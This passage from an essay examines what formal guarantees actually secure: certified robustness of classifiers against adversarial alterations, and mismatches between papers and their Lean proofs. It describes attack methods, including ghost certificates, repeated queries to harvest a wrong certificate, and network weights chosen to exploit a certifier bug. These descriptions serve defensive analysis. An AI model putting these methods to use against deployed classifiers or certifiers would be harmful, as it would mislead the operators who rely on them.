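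The measured figures have also changed. The second-placed CIFAR-10 classifier scored 75.3 per cent against RobustBench's standard set of automated attacks, which would have put it first. An attack that used Athalye and colleagues' trick of approximating a step in the gradient computation lowered that to 73.1 per cent. The leader gets 93.7 per cent of unaltered images right and 73.7 per cent under attack. The latter is well above the 47 per cent of 2018, but it is only the lowest accuracy any attack has produced so far.

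*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for the same classifiers, which label network traffic rather than images. Accuracy under attack was higher in every comparison, and the widest gap was 100 per cent to 70 per cent. The true figures probably lie between the two. The attack was a weak one, built against a different classifier, and accuracy under attack counts only traffic that the classifier had handled correctly before the attack. The certificates were cautious because each relied on only 200 noisy samples.

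For images, adversarial training has the better record against alterations of a realistic size. Smoothing guarantees a minimum accuracy that no attack can lower, but mostly for very small alterations. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, certified radii are typically smaller than alterations that people can't notice.

### Certificates for manipulated images

Cullen, Montague, Erfani and Rubinstein raise a more basic objection in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025). A certified radius is a distance within which the classifier's answer stays the same, whether or not that answer is right. Researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which holds when the image is unaltered and the answer is correct. The operator of a deployed system, unlike a researcher working with test images, doesn't know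 the correct answer.

If an attacker has already altered a photograph of a stop sign so that the classifier returns "speed limit", the certificate shows that "speed limit" is a stable answer. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, smoothing would give it a certified radius of 0.34 on every image.

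An attacker can make a classifier give a wrong answer with a large certified radius. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues did this by altering ImageNet photographs in ways people could hardly notice, and some of the resulting radii were larger than those of the original photographs. They stress that the certificates remain valid. An alteration that changes the answer must be larger than the original's certified radius, but it can still be too small to notice. An operator who treats a large radius as a sign that the answer is correct would trust some of these wrong answers more than the classifier's answers on the original photographs.

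Certificates can also help attackers. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, found that an attacker who can read a classifier's certificates can usually find smaller successful alterations than one who can't, and they recommend keeping certificates confidential. Doing so would remove one of the main attractions of a certificate, that outsiders can check it.

The guarantee also depends on how the theorem measures changes to an image. Attackers can rotate an image, shift it sideways or photograph it from another angle. Suppose a black-and-white image of 224 by 224 pixels has a single vertical edge spanning its full height. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel switches 224 pixels between black and white. With three colour values per pixel, the ℓ2 size of the change is √672, or about 26. That is more than twenty times the radius of 1.16 in the earlier example, yet nobody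 would notice the shift. The classifier may still label the shifted image correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

Cullen and colleagues worry most about the word "guarantee". An operator who believes a classifier is certified against adversarial examples may see no need for other protection, and they fear the result will be "security theater". De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had the same worry about verified programs. Cullen and colleagues don't document any operator making this mistake, so the risk is plausible, but its size is unknown.

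They agree that partial protection is better than none, but expect the false confidence to outweigh the benefit in many cases. That seems too pessimistic for operators who know what the radius means. Such an operator can use a certified classifier and keep every other safeguard. Certification then does no harm, as long as the classifier's accuracy is acceptable and the certificates stay private.

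### The defence of certification

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) answers mostly yes (ℓp is the family of norms that includes ℓ1 and ℓ2). Its first argument is that resistance to small alterations is a minimal requirement. If a classifier changes its answer when each colour value changes by less than one level, nobody should use it where security matters, whatever else it can do. This agrees with much of what Cullen and colleagues say, since a system can meet a minimal requirement and still be unsafe.

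The second argument is that certification ends the contest between attackers and defenders, at least for the alterations it covers. History supports this. When Athalye and colleagues chose their nine defences, they left out two others from the same conference because those came with proofs. Attackers who have beaten certified classifiers since then have mostly gone outside the theorem's assumptions, by using larger alterations or exploiting rounding errors and bugs. Unlike the developers of the 30 broken defences, a developer with a sound certificate can stop worrying about one class of attack and work on the others.

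The paper also disputes the common belief that a classifier must give up accuracy to become robust. In principle, if every two images with different correct answers are more than 2r apart, a classifier can be right on all of them and keep the same answer within distance r of each. The smoothed ImageNet classifiers did lose accuracy as the noise increased, but this tradeoff may come from the smoothing method rather than from robustness itself.

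These arguments justify certifying stability under small alterations as one requirement among several, but they don't show that most attackers would use small alterations. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a content filter can crop it, add a border or draw over part of it, and doesn't care if the result looks different from the original.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A false assumption is much more dangerous when an attacker can exploit it than when it causes errors only by chance. Without an attacker, P(not A) in the risk formula is how often the assumption fails. Suppose a classifier's certificates are wrong for one image in a million. A service that handles 1,000 ordinary photographs a day would receive such an image about once in three years, and the error would probably do no harm.

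An attacker with a copy of the classifier who tests 1,000 images a second would need about 17 minutes on average to find an image where A fails, even by guessing at random. The attacker can then use that image repeatedly, when it does the most damage. This raises both P(not A) and the probability of harm when A fails, so the operator can learn almost nothing about the risk from how often A fails on ordinary photographs.

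Adding a second defence helps less against an attacker than against random errors, because an attacker can search for an alteration that defeats both. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences, one of which combined several networks trained to differ from one another so that the same alteration would not fool them all.

The certifier may contain the false assumption. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three vulnerabilities in a published certifier, two caused by bugs and one by rounding. One bug affected networks with small weights. An attacker who chose a network's initial weights could make the certifier certify images as robust when they were not, even after robust training. The attacker could then post the network online as robust, and anyone who checked it with that certifier would get the same false result. The paper's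 own certifier is proved free of all three problems.

Developers can reduce this danger by basing the proof on things the attacker can't influence. Randomized smoothing does this fairly well. Its proof assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, and the defender adds the noise, so the attacker can't change it without tampering with the defender's random numbers. But the proof also assumes a limit on the size of the alteration, and only the attacker decides whether to respect that limit.

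Even a small error probability for each certificate can add up over repeated requests. Each certificate from Cohen and colleagues' procedure has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the operator draws fresh noise each time, an attacker who submits the same image 1,000 times could have up to a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong certificate. Most wrong certificates would overstate the radius only slightly, and the operator can prevent the attack by storing the first result and returning it whenever the same image is submitted again.

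### Translating a claim into formal language

Mathematicians who use proof checkers also have to make sure that the proved statement is the one they care about. The checker works on a formal statement, while people usually read a paper in English, and the checker can't verify that the two match. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) translates results about fitting models to data into Lean. Anthropic's Claude Code helped write the code, but because of this limitation the researchers reviewed the statements themselves.

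In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. This resolved one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. The paper came with a Lean version. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept the theorem as correct because Lean checked it. They dispute only that the check also shows that the written argument is correct.

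They illustrate the problem with the statement that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors p as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) = 1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, the model instead produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, even though the original argument was wrong.

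Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in the Navier–Stokes project. One step in the paper bounds the solution of a simpler equation and its derivatives up to order m, using the source term and its derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean results need source derivatives up to order m + 5, so they are weaker than the paper's claim. They also use a different infinite sum. In another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ from the paper's. Neither difference prevented the final theorem from being proved in Lean, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong.

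A reader who needs only to know whether solutions can blow up can rely on the Lean proof, if its final statement is faithful. But the bound with m + 4 derivatives has no machine-checked support, so anyone who wants to use it in other work should read the paper's proof as critically as any other. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That is a worst-case result, and it doesn't rule out comparing one particular paper with its translation.

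The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out four questions to ask before relying on such a proof, especially one written by AI. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean projects, treats them as the consensus criteria:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement, without hidden axioms?
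4. Does an independent kernel accept the proof?

The fourth guards against kernel bugs such as the one that let through the false Collatz disproof. The second can require a lot of computing power. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory trying to compile it, so he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

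Buzzard illustrates the first question with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so the error would come to light. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous because the statement can still be proved.

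Some statements rest on so many definitions that checking them is a project in itself. The AI company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to state it take about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. The proof is strong evidence that no definition accidentally leaves a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and could not be proved. It is weaker evidence that no definition lets too much onto the list, since a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

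Buzzard also looked at the 290 results with Lean code that OpenAI released in October. For about 38 of them, roughly one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, so a paper can come with Lean code even though Lean hasn't checked its main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise.

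A small audit suggests that such mismatches are more common than kernel errors. In *The Footprint Moved*, Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved.

Software can help with part of the comparison. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that matches each theorem in a paper to its Lean counterpart. A language model checks whether the two statements agree, and an ordinary program checks whether the proof is complete or contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. The model may get a match wrong, but it can't make an unproved theorem count as proved.

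Some results hardly need to be translated into a formal language. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that a language model settled nine of 100 open conjectures, some of them by finding a counterexample. The paper works several of these out in full, so a reader can check them by hand without using Lean.

For longer theorems, mathematicians can at least limit how much people must read. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) proves a famous result about when a Fourier series converges. The project puts the main statements, and every definition they need beyond those in Lean's standard mathematics library, into a single file of 170 lines, less than a hundredth of its total length. A separate program confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the file, and a reader who knows the subject can check the file in an afternoon.
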